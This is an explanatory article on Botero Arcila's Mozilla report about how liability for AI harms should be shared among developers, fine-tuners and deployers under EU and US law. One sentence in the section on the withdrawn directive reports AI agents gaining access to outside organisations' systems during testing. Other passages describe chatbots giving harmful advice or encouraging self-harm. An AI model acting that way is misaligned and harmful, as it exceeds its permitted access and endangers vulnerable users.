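# Beatriz Botero Arcila's Mozilla report on AI liability along the value chain

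## What the report is and the legal problem it addresses

"AI Liability Along the Value Chain" is a report by the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Mozilla commissioned the report and published it on 1 April 2025. Botero Arcila proposes that the companies that contribute to an AI system share liability when a victim can show fault, that the law make proof easier for victims, and that stricter rules apply in some cases.

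The report dates from April 2025, though some references give 2024, which would make it advice on two pending EU bills. By April 2025, the EU had adopted one of them, the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), which covers harm from defective products and now treats software as a product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had announced that it would withdraw the other, the AI Liability Directive (AILD). Mozilla (2025) presented the report as a way into the questions that the withdrawal left open, since businesses and consumers would now face different liability rules in each of the 27 member states. This account of the report's claims relies on Mozilla's announcement and a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Botero Arcila is a faculty associate. Further detail comes from her academic papers, which are cited by title.

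### Many companies, one system

The AI value chain is the set of companies that contribute to an AI system, from data suppliers to the organisation that uses it. Botero Arcila's journal article of the same title, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), divides the life of a system into at least three stages: programming, fine-tuning and implementation. A different company may handle each stage, and others sell components, such as data that people have already labelled. Here, the developer is the company that trains the underlying general-purpose model, the fine-tuner trains or adapts that model further for a particular use, and the deployer uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to the public.

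Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, gave a US Senate forum an example. A company that provides mental health services takes a model from a leading AI lab, fine-tunes it and offers it as a chatbot to people in difficulty. The chatbot then gives a user advice that makes them worse. Should the lab or the mental health company pay? Even in this short chain, where one company both fine-tunes and deploys the model, each side has an argument. The lab can argue that it never set out to build a counsellor, and the mental health company can argue that it never trained the model.

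General-purpose models make such disputes more likely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that a single model can support many different uses, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. The developer may know little about any one use, and the deployer may know little about the model.

Mozilla uses the phrase AI's "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of working out which of the several companies that contributed to a system is responsible for a harm. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, Botero Arcila says it is often unclear what each company's responsibilities should have been and how each one contributed to the output. An accident may result from mistakes by several companies rather than from a single cause.

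Many hands are not peculiar to AI, though. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, concedes that courts already deal with complex industries such as energy and pharmaceuticals. Nor is there any shortage of human conduct to examine, since people design AI systems, choose the training data and act on the results. She locates the difference in three properties of the technology:

- AI systems are opaque. The person at the receiving end rarely has a concrete sense of how the system got from input to output. The chatbot's user sees the bad advice and nothing behind it.
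- They are complex. Many parts and actors are involved, and the behaviour of the whole does not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of the parts. The lab's model and the fine-tuner's data might each look harmless on inspection and still produce bad advice together.
- They are autonomous, in the limited sense that they can produce outputs of a kind that nobody explicitly programmed. An investigator who looks for the line of code containing the advice will not find one.

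The wrong person may also be blamed. Many systems have a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the output, such as a safety driver or a recruiter. Botero Arcila cites American scholarship according to which courts tend to hold that person liable rather than the company that designed or deployed the system. An expert group that advised the Commission found a similar tendency in Europe, where national laws tend to assume that the driver of an automated vehicle is in full control. Research on how people work with machines gives little support to that assumption. People often defer to the system, and some cannot take effective control when it hands over to them. If liability is meant to compensate victims and encourage those who can prevent harm to do so, the human supervisor is often the wrong person to hold liable.

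### What a victim has to prove

By default, a loss stays with the person who suffers it. Liability law sets out when somebody else must bear it instead. In EU countries, as Botero Arcila summarises them, the victim typically has to show damage, fault on the part of the defendant, and a causal link between the two. (Common-law countries such as the United States usually count four elements, because they split fault into a duty of care and a breach of that duty.)

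AI can cause trouble at each of these points. Damage is easy to show when a car breaks someone's leg, but much harder when recruitment software ranks a woman lower because of her sex, since she sees only a rejection. To show fault, she would have to find the careless act, which might be the developer's choice of training data or the employer's failure to test what it bought, and then connect that act to her own rejection. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which was later abandoned, the European Commission warned that all this may be "difficult or prohibitively expensive" for victims, and that some will not claim at all.

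Lawmakers can make a victim's case easier to prove by changing the type of liability. Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take due care. A hospital would be liable if it kept using a diagnostic tool after the developer warned of errors, but not if it had no way of knowing about them. Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, and in the EU the victim does not have to prove fault. If faulty software makes an insulin pump deliver the wrong dose, the manufacturer must compensate the patient even if its engineers were careful. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

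Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault and, in its fullest form, without proof of a defect. Under that fullest form, the operator of a delivery robot would pay for a pedestrian's injury even if the robot had worked as designed. Lawyers often call product liability "strict" too, as Botero Arcila does in her 2023 paper, although it requires proof of a defect. That requirement matters a lot for AI, because proving a defect in a trained model can be nearly as hard as proving carelessness.

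The choice matters most when nobody has been careless. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, uses medical AI as her example in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. Clinicians use black-box systems for their accuracy, but when a system harms a patient, it is often unclear who, if anyone, was at fault. Under a fault-based rule, a patient who cannot identify a fault bears the loss.

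A second set of rules determines who must prove what. The party with the burden of proof must prove a fact or lose on it. If an applicant has to prove that recruitment software discriminated, and the evidence is evenly balanced, the applicant loses. A rebuttable presumption shifts that burden by having the court take the fact as true unless the other side disproves it. The employer might then have to show that the applicant lacked a required qualification.

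Other rules apply once several companies are liable. Suppose a court finds a developer, a fine-tuner and a clinic all responsible for a patient's loss of €90,000. Joint and several liability lets the patient recover the whole sum from any one of them. If the clinic pays, it has a right of recourse, which lets it recover a share from each of the others, perhaps €30,000. If the fine-tuner has gone bankrupt, the patient still gets the full €90,000, and the clinic bears the risk of not recovering the fine-tuner's share. The problem of many hands remains, but the companies now have to work out their shares, and they at least have contracts and technical records to work from.

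### The AI Liability Directive

The EU's attempt to adapt these rules to AI began with a more radical idea than the Commission eventually proposed. In 2020, the European Parliament passed a resolution by the German conservative Axel Voss that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to Parliament's history of the bill, *AI liability directive*. In the Commission's public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most of the businesses that replied thought strict liability disproportionate.

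The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 postponed a decision on strict liability. Its first stage kept fault-based liability and eased only the burden of proof. A later review would consider whether some cases needed strict liability, probably with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool" and declined to reverse the burden of proof outright, because it thought greater exposure to claims might hamper innovation. It also made a commercial case for common rules, based on forecasts from its own preparatory work that can no longer be checked. It expected the rules to raise the value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7% and add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market.

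Article 1 of the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, lists two subjects, the disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof, and the draft has a tool for each.

The first tool was a power for national courts to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system that a claimant suspected of causing damage. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs, and its "high-risk" category includes recruitment software. The second tool was a rebuttable presumption of causation. If a claimant showed that a company had breached its duties under the AI Act, the court would presume that the breach led to the harm unless the company proved otherwise. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court found the causal link too difficult for the claimant to prove.

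The bill was broader than the PLD in some respects. It covered claims against anyone at fault, not only manufacturers, and for any type of damage, including discrimination. But it left the meaning of fault, causation and damage to national law. Duffourc regards this as its central weakness, because a presumption about causation does little to help a victim who cannot establish fault.

Mozilla had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. In its response to the proposed directive, the Mozilla Foundation welcomed the idea, then traced the "claimant journey" of a rejected job applicant, which it considered a straightforward case. The applicant must first find out that software was involved, which the employer may never have disclosed. She must also know that the directive gives her a route to compensation and decide whom to pursue, a step Mozilla thought "close to impossible" given the number of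 companies in the chain. She then asks for documents without knowing quite what to ask for, and the company can refuse without consequence. To get a court order, she needs a convincing case that the system could be linked to her rejection. If she gets the documents, she has to pay an expert to read them because they were written for regulators and technical certifiers.

To address these obstacles, the earlier response asked for more public disclosure by developers and deployers, ways to shift the cost of experts to defendants, and better access to evidence about systems outside the high-risk category. It also asked lawmakers to consider moving the burden of proof to the defendant once a claim was plausible and sufficiently substantiated. Easier proof and better access to evidence are also central to the 2025 report's proposal, and Mozilla's announcement of the report refers to the earlier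 response. Mozilla had already taken a public position when it commissioned the report, and the report supports much of that position.

By then the bill was failing. Parliament had suspended work on it until the EU adopted the AI Act, and discussions resumed only in 2024. On 21 January 2025 Voss, who was steering the bill through Parliament, published a timetable that planned adoption for February 2026. According to Louise Freeman, a lawyer at Covington, a six-week consultation opened on 3 February, and on 11 February the Commission listed the bill for withdrawal in its work programme for the year. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The annex to the programme, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, added that the Commission would assess whether to put forward another proposal or choose a different approach.

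Sources date the withdrawal differently because it happened in steps. The Commission announced it in February 2025 and approved it on 16 July, and a spokesperson confirmed it that month (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (European Commission, 2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. On 3 December, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted down a proposal to challenge the decision in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

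As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no replacement. Pressure for one grew in the autumn, after incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. In a plenary debate on 22 October, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal and said the AI Act and the PLD already cover parts of the problem (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). The assessment that the Commission promised in February 2025 still seems to be outstanding, since *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), a statement dated 10 November by Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, treats it as an open matter. On 11 November the Commission proposed a large new digital law, the Digital Fairness Act, but that is a consumer protection measure aimed at practices such as manipulative and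 addictive design.

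## The report's proposal: shared liability for fault, with easier proof

Botero Arcila's report covers three decisions that any legislature replacing the AILD would face. According to Mozilla's summary, lawmakers first choose a liability regime, then decide how companies along the value chain share liability under it, and finally decide whether and how to correct the imbalance between what those companies know about a system and what its victims know.

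Botero Arcila proposes that, as a baseline, each company be liable for its own proven failure to take care. To make this workable, she would lighten or shift the burden of proof and improve access to evidence. She reserves product liability or strict liability for some cases.

### Choosing the regime

The argument for fault is mostly about incentives. A company has a reason to take care if doing so lets it avoid liability. Strict liability also rewards care, and Botero Arcila's 2023 draft acknowledges that it spares courts from working out how much care would have been enough. But she is concerned that strict liability for producers gives deployers and victims no reason to be careful, even where their conduct can also lead to an accident. She draws here on Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), who study how liability rules affect the incentives of producers, users and bystanders.

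Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that a "high-risk" label is not enough to justify strict liability. Like Botero Arcila, Wu combines fault with transparency duties and disclosure of evidence, but warns against extending presumptions of fault too far and so seems less willing to shift the burden of proof. A contributor to Lawfare prefers negligence because it makes courts examine the people who build and manage AI systems, whereas product liability focuses on the product's features.

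Mozilla did not list the cases in which the law should be stricter when it announced the report, but Botero Arcila describes two usual grounds for strict liability in her draft. One is that an activity creates a foreseeable and significant risk even when everyone takes due care, as a heavy delivery robot on a crowded pavement might. The other is that victims would find it extremely difficult to prove a fault or a defect.

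This second ground is awkward for her proposal, because difficulty of proof is the central problem with opaque AI in general. If courts read the ground broadly, the exception would cover so many cases that fault would no longer be the baseline. Easier proof helps keep the exception narrow, since a victim who can get the technical records and have an expert explain them has less need for liability without fault.

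The draft also discusses an intermediate option from the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst, based on employers' liability for their staff. A company that uses AI for a sophisticated task would face the same liability as one that gives the task to a human. If a bank must pay for a clerk's careless mistake, it would also have to pay when its software makes an equivalent one.

### Sharing liability along the chain

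*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers and deployers each know only part of the system, so a rule that puts the whole burden on either makes that company liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila proposes that courts consider factors including each company's expertise and the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient.

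Courts also need a rule for accidents where nobody can tell whose mistake caused the harm. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules that her draft relies on, divide the loss by probability. A company whose conduct had a 60% chance of being the cause would bear 60% of the loss, and if nobody can estimate the chances, the companies pay equal shares. Joint liability protects the victim better, but Buiten and colleagues warn that a company that buys AI from others may have to pay for harm it did not cause and then lack the technical means to prove its supplier's part. Better access to evidence would therefore help these companies as well as victims.

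Botero Arcila's interest in sharing liability goes back to her work on human oversight. In the 2023 draft and the 2024 article that followed it, she asks who should pay when a person was supervising the system, since courts tend to blame that person. One of her examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within a few months in 2018 and 2019. Before the first crash, in Indonesia, an automated system acting on faulty sensor data forced the aircraft's nose down 26 times in ten minutes. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals and training, yet it initially blamed the pilots. Indonesian investigators held Boeing and the US aviation regulator primarily responsible, but put some of the blame on the pilots, the maintenance crews and a component supplier.

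Nanda Min Htin, an AI governance lawyer, calls the person in this position a "liability sponge". Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver was plainly distracted, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and a company that relies on them to do so can foresee such lapses.

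Whether dividing fault by percentage solves this depends on how people assign the percentages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases such as a voice-cloning scam and an accidental deletion of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, and 36% assigned some to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked participants to divide it again.

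In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user absorbed part of the AI's share. This figure overstates the problem because it includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 27% of the answers. The participants worked from short written scenarios, and the study did not separate developers from deployers, so it cannot predict verdicts along a whole value chain. But it suggests that fault-sharing can cost victims money even when the law favours them, since any fault that jurors assign to a victim reduces the compensation.

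### Why fault needs easier proof

An invented example, not taken from Botero Arcila's work, shows why the two halves of her proposal belong together. Suppose an AI system's expected harm (the size of the possible losses multiplied by their probability) is 100 if nobody takes precautions. The developer can test the system at a cost of 20, which removes 50 of the harm. The deployer can monitor it at a cost of 10, which removes another 30. Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, so both are worth taking.

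Assume that the deployer monitors. If the developer skips testing, expected harm of 70 remains, and the developer must compensate victims who can prove its fault. What it does next depends on how often they succeed:

| Victims prove fault | Developer expects to pay if it skips testing | Cost of testing | Developer's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in five | 14 | 20 | Skip the test |
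| Three times in five | 42 | 20 | Test |

The duty of care is the same in both rows. Only the victims' chance of proving a breach differs, and the developer switches to testing once that chance passes about 29%. If a court took a narrower view of causation and charged the developer only for the 50 that testing would have prevented, the expected payments would be 10 and 30, and the developer would make the same choices.

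Fault-based liability also leaves some harm uncompensated. In the example, expected harm of 20 remains even if both companies take care. Nobody is at fault for that harm, so the victims bear it, no matter how easy it is to prove fault.

Changing the burden of proof has precedents. Botero Arcila notes that in medical malpractice cases, the burden of producing evidence tends to fall on the party that controls it. Courts and legislators elsewhere have considered how dangerous an activity is, how serious the damage could be and how hard it is for the victim to get evidence. All of these could justify easing the burden of proof for someone injured by an opaque AI system.

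But access to evidence may not be enough, because a company that never tested its system has no test results to disclose. Rane (2026) points out in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the parties best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. If victims must prove what a company knew, ignorance can be a good defence. Moving the burden of proof to the company changes this, because the company then needs records to show that it took care.

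*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes a stricter version of the same idea. Developers and deployers would be jointly liable for AI systems in continuous use, and a developer could avoid liability only by sufficiently disclosing the inputs to its system. This gives developers a strong reason to disclose those inputs from the start. Botero Arcila's approach depends more on a victim first bringing a plausible claim.

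### How liability fits with prior regulation

Botero Arcila argues that where laws such as the AI Act already apply, policymakers should consider how liability rules will interact with them. In her 2024 article, she explains that regulation is not a substitute for liability because it gives injured people no rights and few ways to seek redress, and may leave some companies with too little reason to take precautions. For instance, a regulator might make an employer fix its recruitment software, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected would receive nothing. In her earlier draft, she adds that a safety measure can make sense for society as a whole while the remaining harm falls on particular people, often members of minorities.

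But regulation can make fault much easier to prove. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A claimant who shows that a company breached one of these duties does not have to persuade a court from scratch that a careful company would have acted differently. The AILD would have used this approach, matching each duty to the company that could fulfil it. A developer would have been at fault for poor training data or inadequate oversight tools, and a deployer for ignoring the instructions or feeding the system irrelevant data.

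This approach gives less help to victims of less regulated systems, even though those systems can also be opaque. Companies do not have to produce the same records for systems outside the high-risk category, and the AILD's disclosure power did not cover those systems either. Botero Arcila recommends that courts be able to order disclosure for any AI system once a claimant has made a plausible case. If no documentation exists, courts should be able to make the company explain afterwards, as far as possible, how the system works.

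She also objects to the AILD's exclusion of systems that only advise a human decision-maker. The Commission reasoned that a human decision is easy to trace. Her counterexample is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's algorithm helped label tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Civil servants reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but nobody told them why the scores were so high. The exclusion could also let a designer limit its liability by adding a human reviewer who only appears to have control.

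### Two test cases

Botero Arcila tests the EU proposals of 2022 on one invented case and one real one. In the invented case, the autopilot of a car called the Gauss swerves into a kerb and injures the driver. The manufacturer tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warns the driver to take over less than a second before impact. The facts resemble those of a real lawsuit in Los Angeles, in which a jury awarded a Tesla driver nothing. One juror said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

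The driver could rely on product liability because the Gauss is a product and she suffered a bodily injury. She could argue that a handover of less than a second does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, at least for an ordinary driver rather than a racing driver, and ask for the technical records to support this. Botero Arcila assumes, for simplicity, that the AI Act's duties apply to the car, although the EU regulates vehicles separately. If the records showed that the controls breached mandatory safety requirements, the court would presume a defect. If the controls met the relevant standard, she would probably struggle to make her case. Her own carelessness could reduce her compensation but would probably not eliminate it.

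Much therefore depends on the people who write technical standards. If their standards reflect the research on human attention, a one-second handover will fail the test. Otherwise, the manufacturer can argue that regulation required a human supervisor, the supervisor can argue that the controls were unusable, and the victim may recover damages from neither.

In the real case, Austria's postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings and sold the results for targeted advertising. One man, who had not consented and was offended by the party it assigned to him, sought €1,000 in compensation. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a claimant must show damage and a causal link, as well as a breach of data protection law, to receive compensation. Better evidence about the algorithm would not have helped him show damage. Botero Arcila therefore suggests extending the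 tools for obtaining evidence to areas such as discrimination law, where a victim can ask a court to stop a practice without first proving a loss.

### When nobody knows what due care is

A more basic objection is that fault means falling short of a standard, and AI has few settled standards. Botero Arcila lists this among the main difficulties for victims. Htin explains it with the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The test is easy to apply to the numerical example above, because everybody knows that spending 20 prevents harm of 50. Real developers and courts rarely have such numbers. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool to detect tumours that doctors cannot see. It makes little sense to call a doctor careless for failing to check the tool's results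 by eye.

Htin's solution is to rely on existing standards. A company that followed a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency, would have initial evidence of reasonable care. If a company could not show that it had followed such a framework, and its system caused an unexplained harm, the court would presume negligence. This would give companies a clear target, but it may reward them more for good paperwork than for making their systems safe.

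A better reply comes from Fraser and Suzor (2025), who argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* that lawyers make the problem harder by searching for the technical cause of a single bad output. Using system safety theory, they treat a hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the companies behind it organise their work. A court can then ask which of these conditions each company controlled, what harm it could foresee and what it could have done.

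In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser applies this to companion chatbots, some of which encouraged users to harm themselves. No engineer could have predicted the exact messages, but companies marketed some of these products to people with mental health problems, made them available to children and let users choose abusive personas. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very simple chatbots. A court can decide whether those choices were careless without understanding the model's internal workings.

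The same method could divide responsibility for the mental health chatbot in Mark Surman's example. A court could ask whether the lab warned customers about known problems with vulnerable users, and whether the mental health company tested the chatbot on realistic conversations and gave users a way to reach a person. Disclosure of internal records would help to answer these questions.

Developers may still reply that the chain of events was too strange to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, rejects this defence when it relies only on the novelty or complexity of the causal path. That seems right for the chatbots, where the general danger was obvious even if the details were not. It is less convincing when a well-tested system fails in a way that no reasonable developer could have predicted. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a method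 for dividing fault among the people behind an AI system, finds no fault in such a case, provided that no flaw in the safety design enabled the failure. Its author presents this as protection for good-faith innovation, but it also leaves the victim uncompensated.

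## How EU and US law divide liability among developers, fine-tuners and deployers

Botero Arcila has written both the Mozilla report and a 2025 journal article with almost the same title, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*. Mozilla's announcement of the report mentions only an analysis of EU rules. Her work on component suppliers, which bears more on American law, is in the article.

A hypothetical case can be used to compare EU and US law. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, imagined a mental health company that fine-tunes a lab's model and offers it as a chatbot. In the version used here, a separate clinic offers the chatbot to patients, so the chain has a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer. The chatbot gives a patient harmful advice, she develops severe depression, and her treatment and lost income come to 100,000 euros or dollars.

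### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU

In the EU, the patient would look first to the PLD, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective and that product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration.

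The mental health company developed the chatbot, so it is the chatbot's manufacturer. The lab is most naturally a component manufacturer, because its model is part of the chatbot. If the lab is outside the EU, as many leading labs are, the patient can also claim from the company that imported the model or from the lab's authorised representative in the EU.

The clinic's status is less clear and depends on whose brand the chatbot carries. If the clinic offers the chatbot under its own brand, it counts as a manufacturer and is liable for a defect even if it chose and supervised the product carefully. If it keeps the mental health company's brand, it is probably a distributor at most. A distributor is liable only if the patient cannot identify a liable company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month.

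Liability therefore depends heavily on whose logo is on the chatbot and very little on how the clinic behaved. To hold the clinic responsible for ignoring complaints, or for giving the chatbot to patients in crisis, the claimant would need a fault-based claim under national law.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a manufacturer

A fine-tuner that builds a new product around a model is a manufacturer because it developed that product. Under the PLD, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as its manufacturer. This rule matters more when a company changes a product already on sale, for example by retraining an AI office assistant as a counsellor and reselling it.

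Product safety law may already define which modifications are substantial. If it does not, the PLD sets a test with two parts, and a modification has to meet both:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product riskier, or exposes people to a new or different kind of danger.

Turning an office assistant into a counsellor would probably pass. Teaching it the clinic's opening hours would not.

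On a literal reading, the reference to the risk assessment means that if the lab foresaw customers turning its assistant into a counsellor, the change is not substantial and the fine-tuner does not become a manufacturer by this route. A lab that thinks harder about future uses could therefore keep more of the liability. Rane's concern that the law can reward ignorance applies here too, although a lab that foresees a danger can also do something about it.

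Parties are also likely to dispute who has control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product if it authorises or consents to modifications, or if it can still supply updates. A lab that hosts its model and sells fine-tuning as a service seems to have much more control than one whose customers have downloaded the model. If the modification was made within the lab's control, the lab cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the original sale.

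Each company has a defence designed for its position in the chain. The lab can try to prove that the defect comes from the chatbot's design or from the mental health company's instructions. A company that modified an existing product can try to prove that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. What counts as an unaffected part is much less clear for a neural network than for a refurbished washing machine with a new motor, since fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others.

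Any of the companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. This defence could appeal to AI developers, but courts will have to reconcile it with the preamble, under which a manufacturer is also responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Member states may remove the defence, and Finland, which has long excluded it, plans to keep doing so.

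The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the lab were a non-profit that gave its model away on those terms, the patient could not sue the lab under the PLD, but the mental health company would still be liable for a defect in the model it built into its product. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data for most purposes. The exemption is close to what Surman asked of the US Senate. He wanted liability rules that would not paralyse public-interest projects with fear of claims, but he also warned that some companies use openness as a facade.

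### How the patient would prove her claim

The burden of proof stays with the patient, but the PLD lightens it. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, even if that means compiling new documents from existing records.

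These rules meet two objections that Mozilla raised to the AILD in 2022, that companies could refuse a victim's request without consequence and that victims would receive documents written for regulators. Under the PLD, if a defendant fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes the product is defective.

But the duty applies only to defendants. National law determines whether other companies must hand over documents, so a patient who sues only the mental health company may never see the lab's test results. She may have to sue the lab to find out whether she has a case against it.

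Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, they must presume it caused the damage if the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes.

For opaque AI, the most useful presumption covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her depression, is likely. According to the preamble, a claimant can qualify without describing the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. The presumption could help a great deal in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

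Much of this resembles the rules Botero Arcila wants to make fault-based claims easier to prove. The EU has adopted such rules for product liability but, since it withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD), has no equivalent for fault-based claims.

### Which harms remain under national law

Only individuals can claim under the PLD, and only for death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Victims cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work or for any data they use for work. Pain and suffering count if national law allows compensation for them.

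| Harm | Under the PLD? | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice leads to diagnosed depression | Yes, if the chatbot is defective | Fault or contract |
| The advice causes distress but no medically recognised injury | No | Fault or contract, where national law compensates distress |
| An AI agent destroys someone's family photos | Yes, if restoring them costs money | Fault or contract |
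| The agent destroys a company's records | No | Fault or contract |
| Recruitment software rejects a woman because of her sex | No | Discrimination law or fault |
| A chatbot leaks a patient's records | No | Data protection law or fault |

The PLD does not cover some of the harms from AI that people most commonly worry about, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. The AILD would have covered the recruitment case that Mozilla used in 2022, but the PLD does not, whatever the applicant can prove about the software.

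Even the depressed patient faces an obstacle, because under the PLD's preamble information is not a product, and product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The mental health company could argue that its chatbot caused harm only through words, as a bad self-help book might. She could reply that a chatbot is software, which can cause damage when it runs, and that the defect lies in a system that produces dangerous advice for vulnerable people. Her argument seems stronger, since the PLD expressly covers AI systems and psychological injury, but the text does not settle the point.

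### When the EU rules start to apply

The PLD applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. However, if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the PLD treats the modified system as newly placed on the market, so a chatbot already on sale could later come under the new rules.

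Member states have until 9 December to bring the necessary national laws into force, and many will miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). At least four countries have now passed theirs, but no complete figure for December is available. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on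 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

National laws may also differ more than the PLD permits. The directive generally forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules, but Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption that matters most in AI cases. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

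### Component suppliers in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the PLD. State courts develop most of the rules, including long-standing ones on when a company that supplies a part is liable for the finished product. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law, a summary that many courts follow, the supplier is liable in two situations. The first is when the part itself is defective and the defect causes the harm, as when a faulty valve makes a boiler explode. The second is when the valve is sound, but its supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the boiler's design, and the integration made the boiler defective. A supplier that only sells a sound valve does not have to check every machine its customers build.

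If a court treats the chatbot as a product, the lab will argue that its model is a component with no defect of its own. The patient's best reply is that some risks are already in the model. Surman cites bias and the tendency to state falsehoods, and thinks the upstream developer is usually much better placed to reduce them. But a court might see occasional falsehoods as a known limitation of general-purpose models, which the company building the counselling chatbot should have dealt with.

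The patient would then have to show that the lab took part in the integration. It probably did if its engineers helped choose the therapy data and design the safety filters, but probably not if it only sold access on its standard terms.

Botero Arcila's article starts from this body of law on suppliers of components and raw materials, and draws out five factors for AI cases. Applied to the chatbot, they might work as follows:

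- **Relative expertise.** The lab knows more about how the model behaves, the mental health company should know more about therapy, and the clinic knows its patients.
- **The most efficient stage for safety measures.** The lab can train the model not to encourage self-harm once for all its customers. Only the clinic can easily arrange for a nurse to call a patient back.
- **The context of deployment.** Advice that would be harmless in a general assistant may be dangerous in a service for people in distress, which calls for more care from the companies that chose this use.
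- **Foreseeable uses and risks.** The lab has a weaker excuse if it advertised its model for health care, or if many customers already used it that way.
- **Participation in the outcome.** A court would look at what each company actually contributed to the harmful advice, for example whether the fine-tuning removed a safeguard that the lab had built in.

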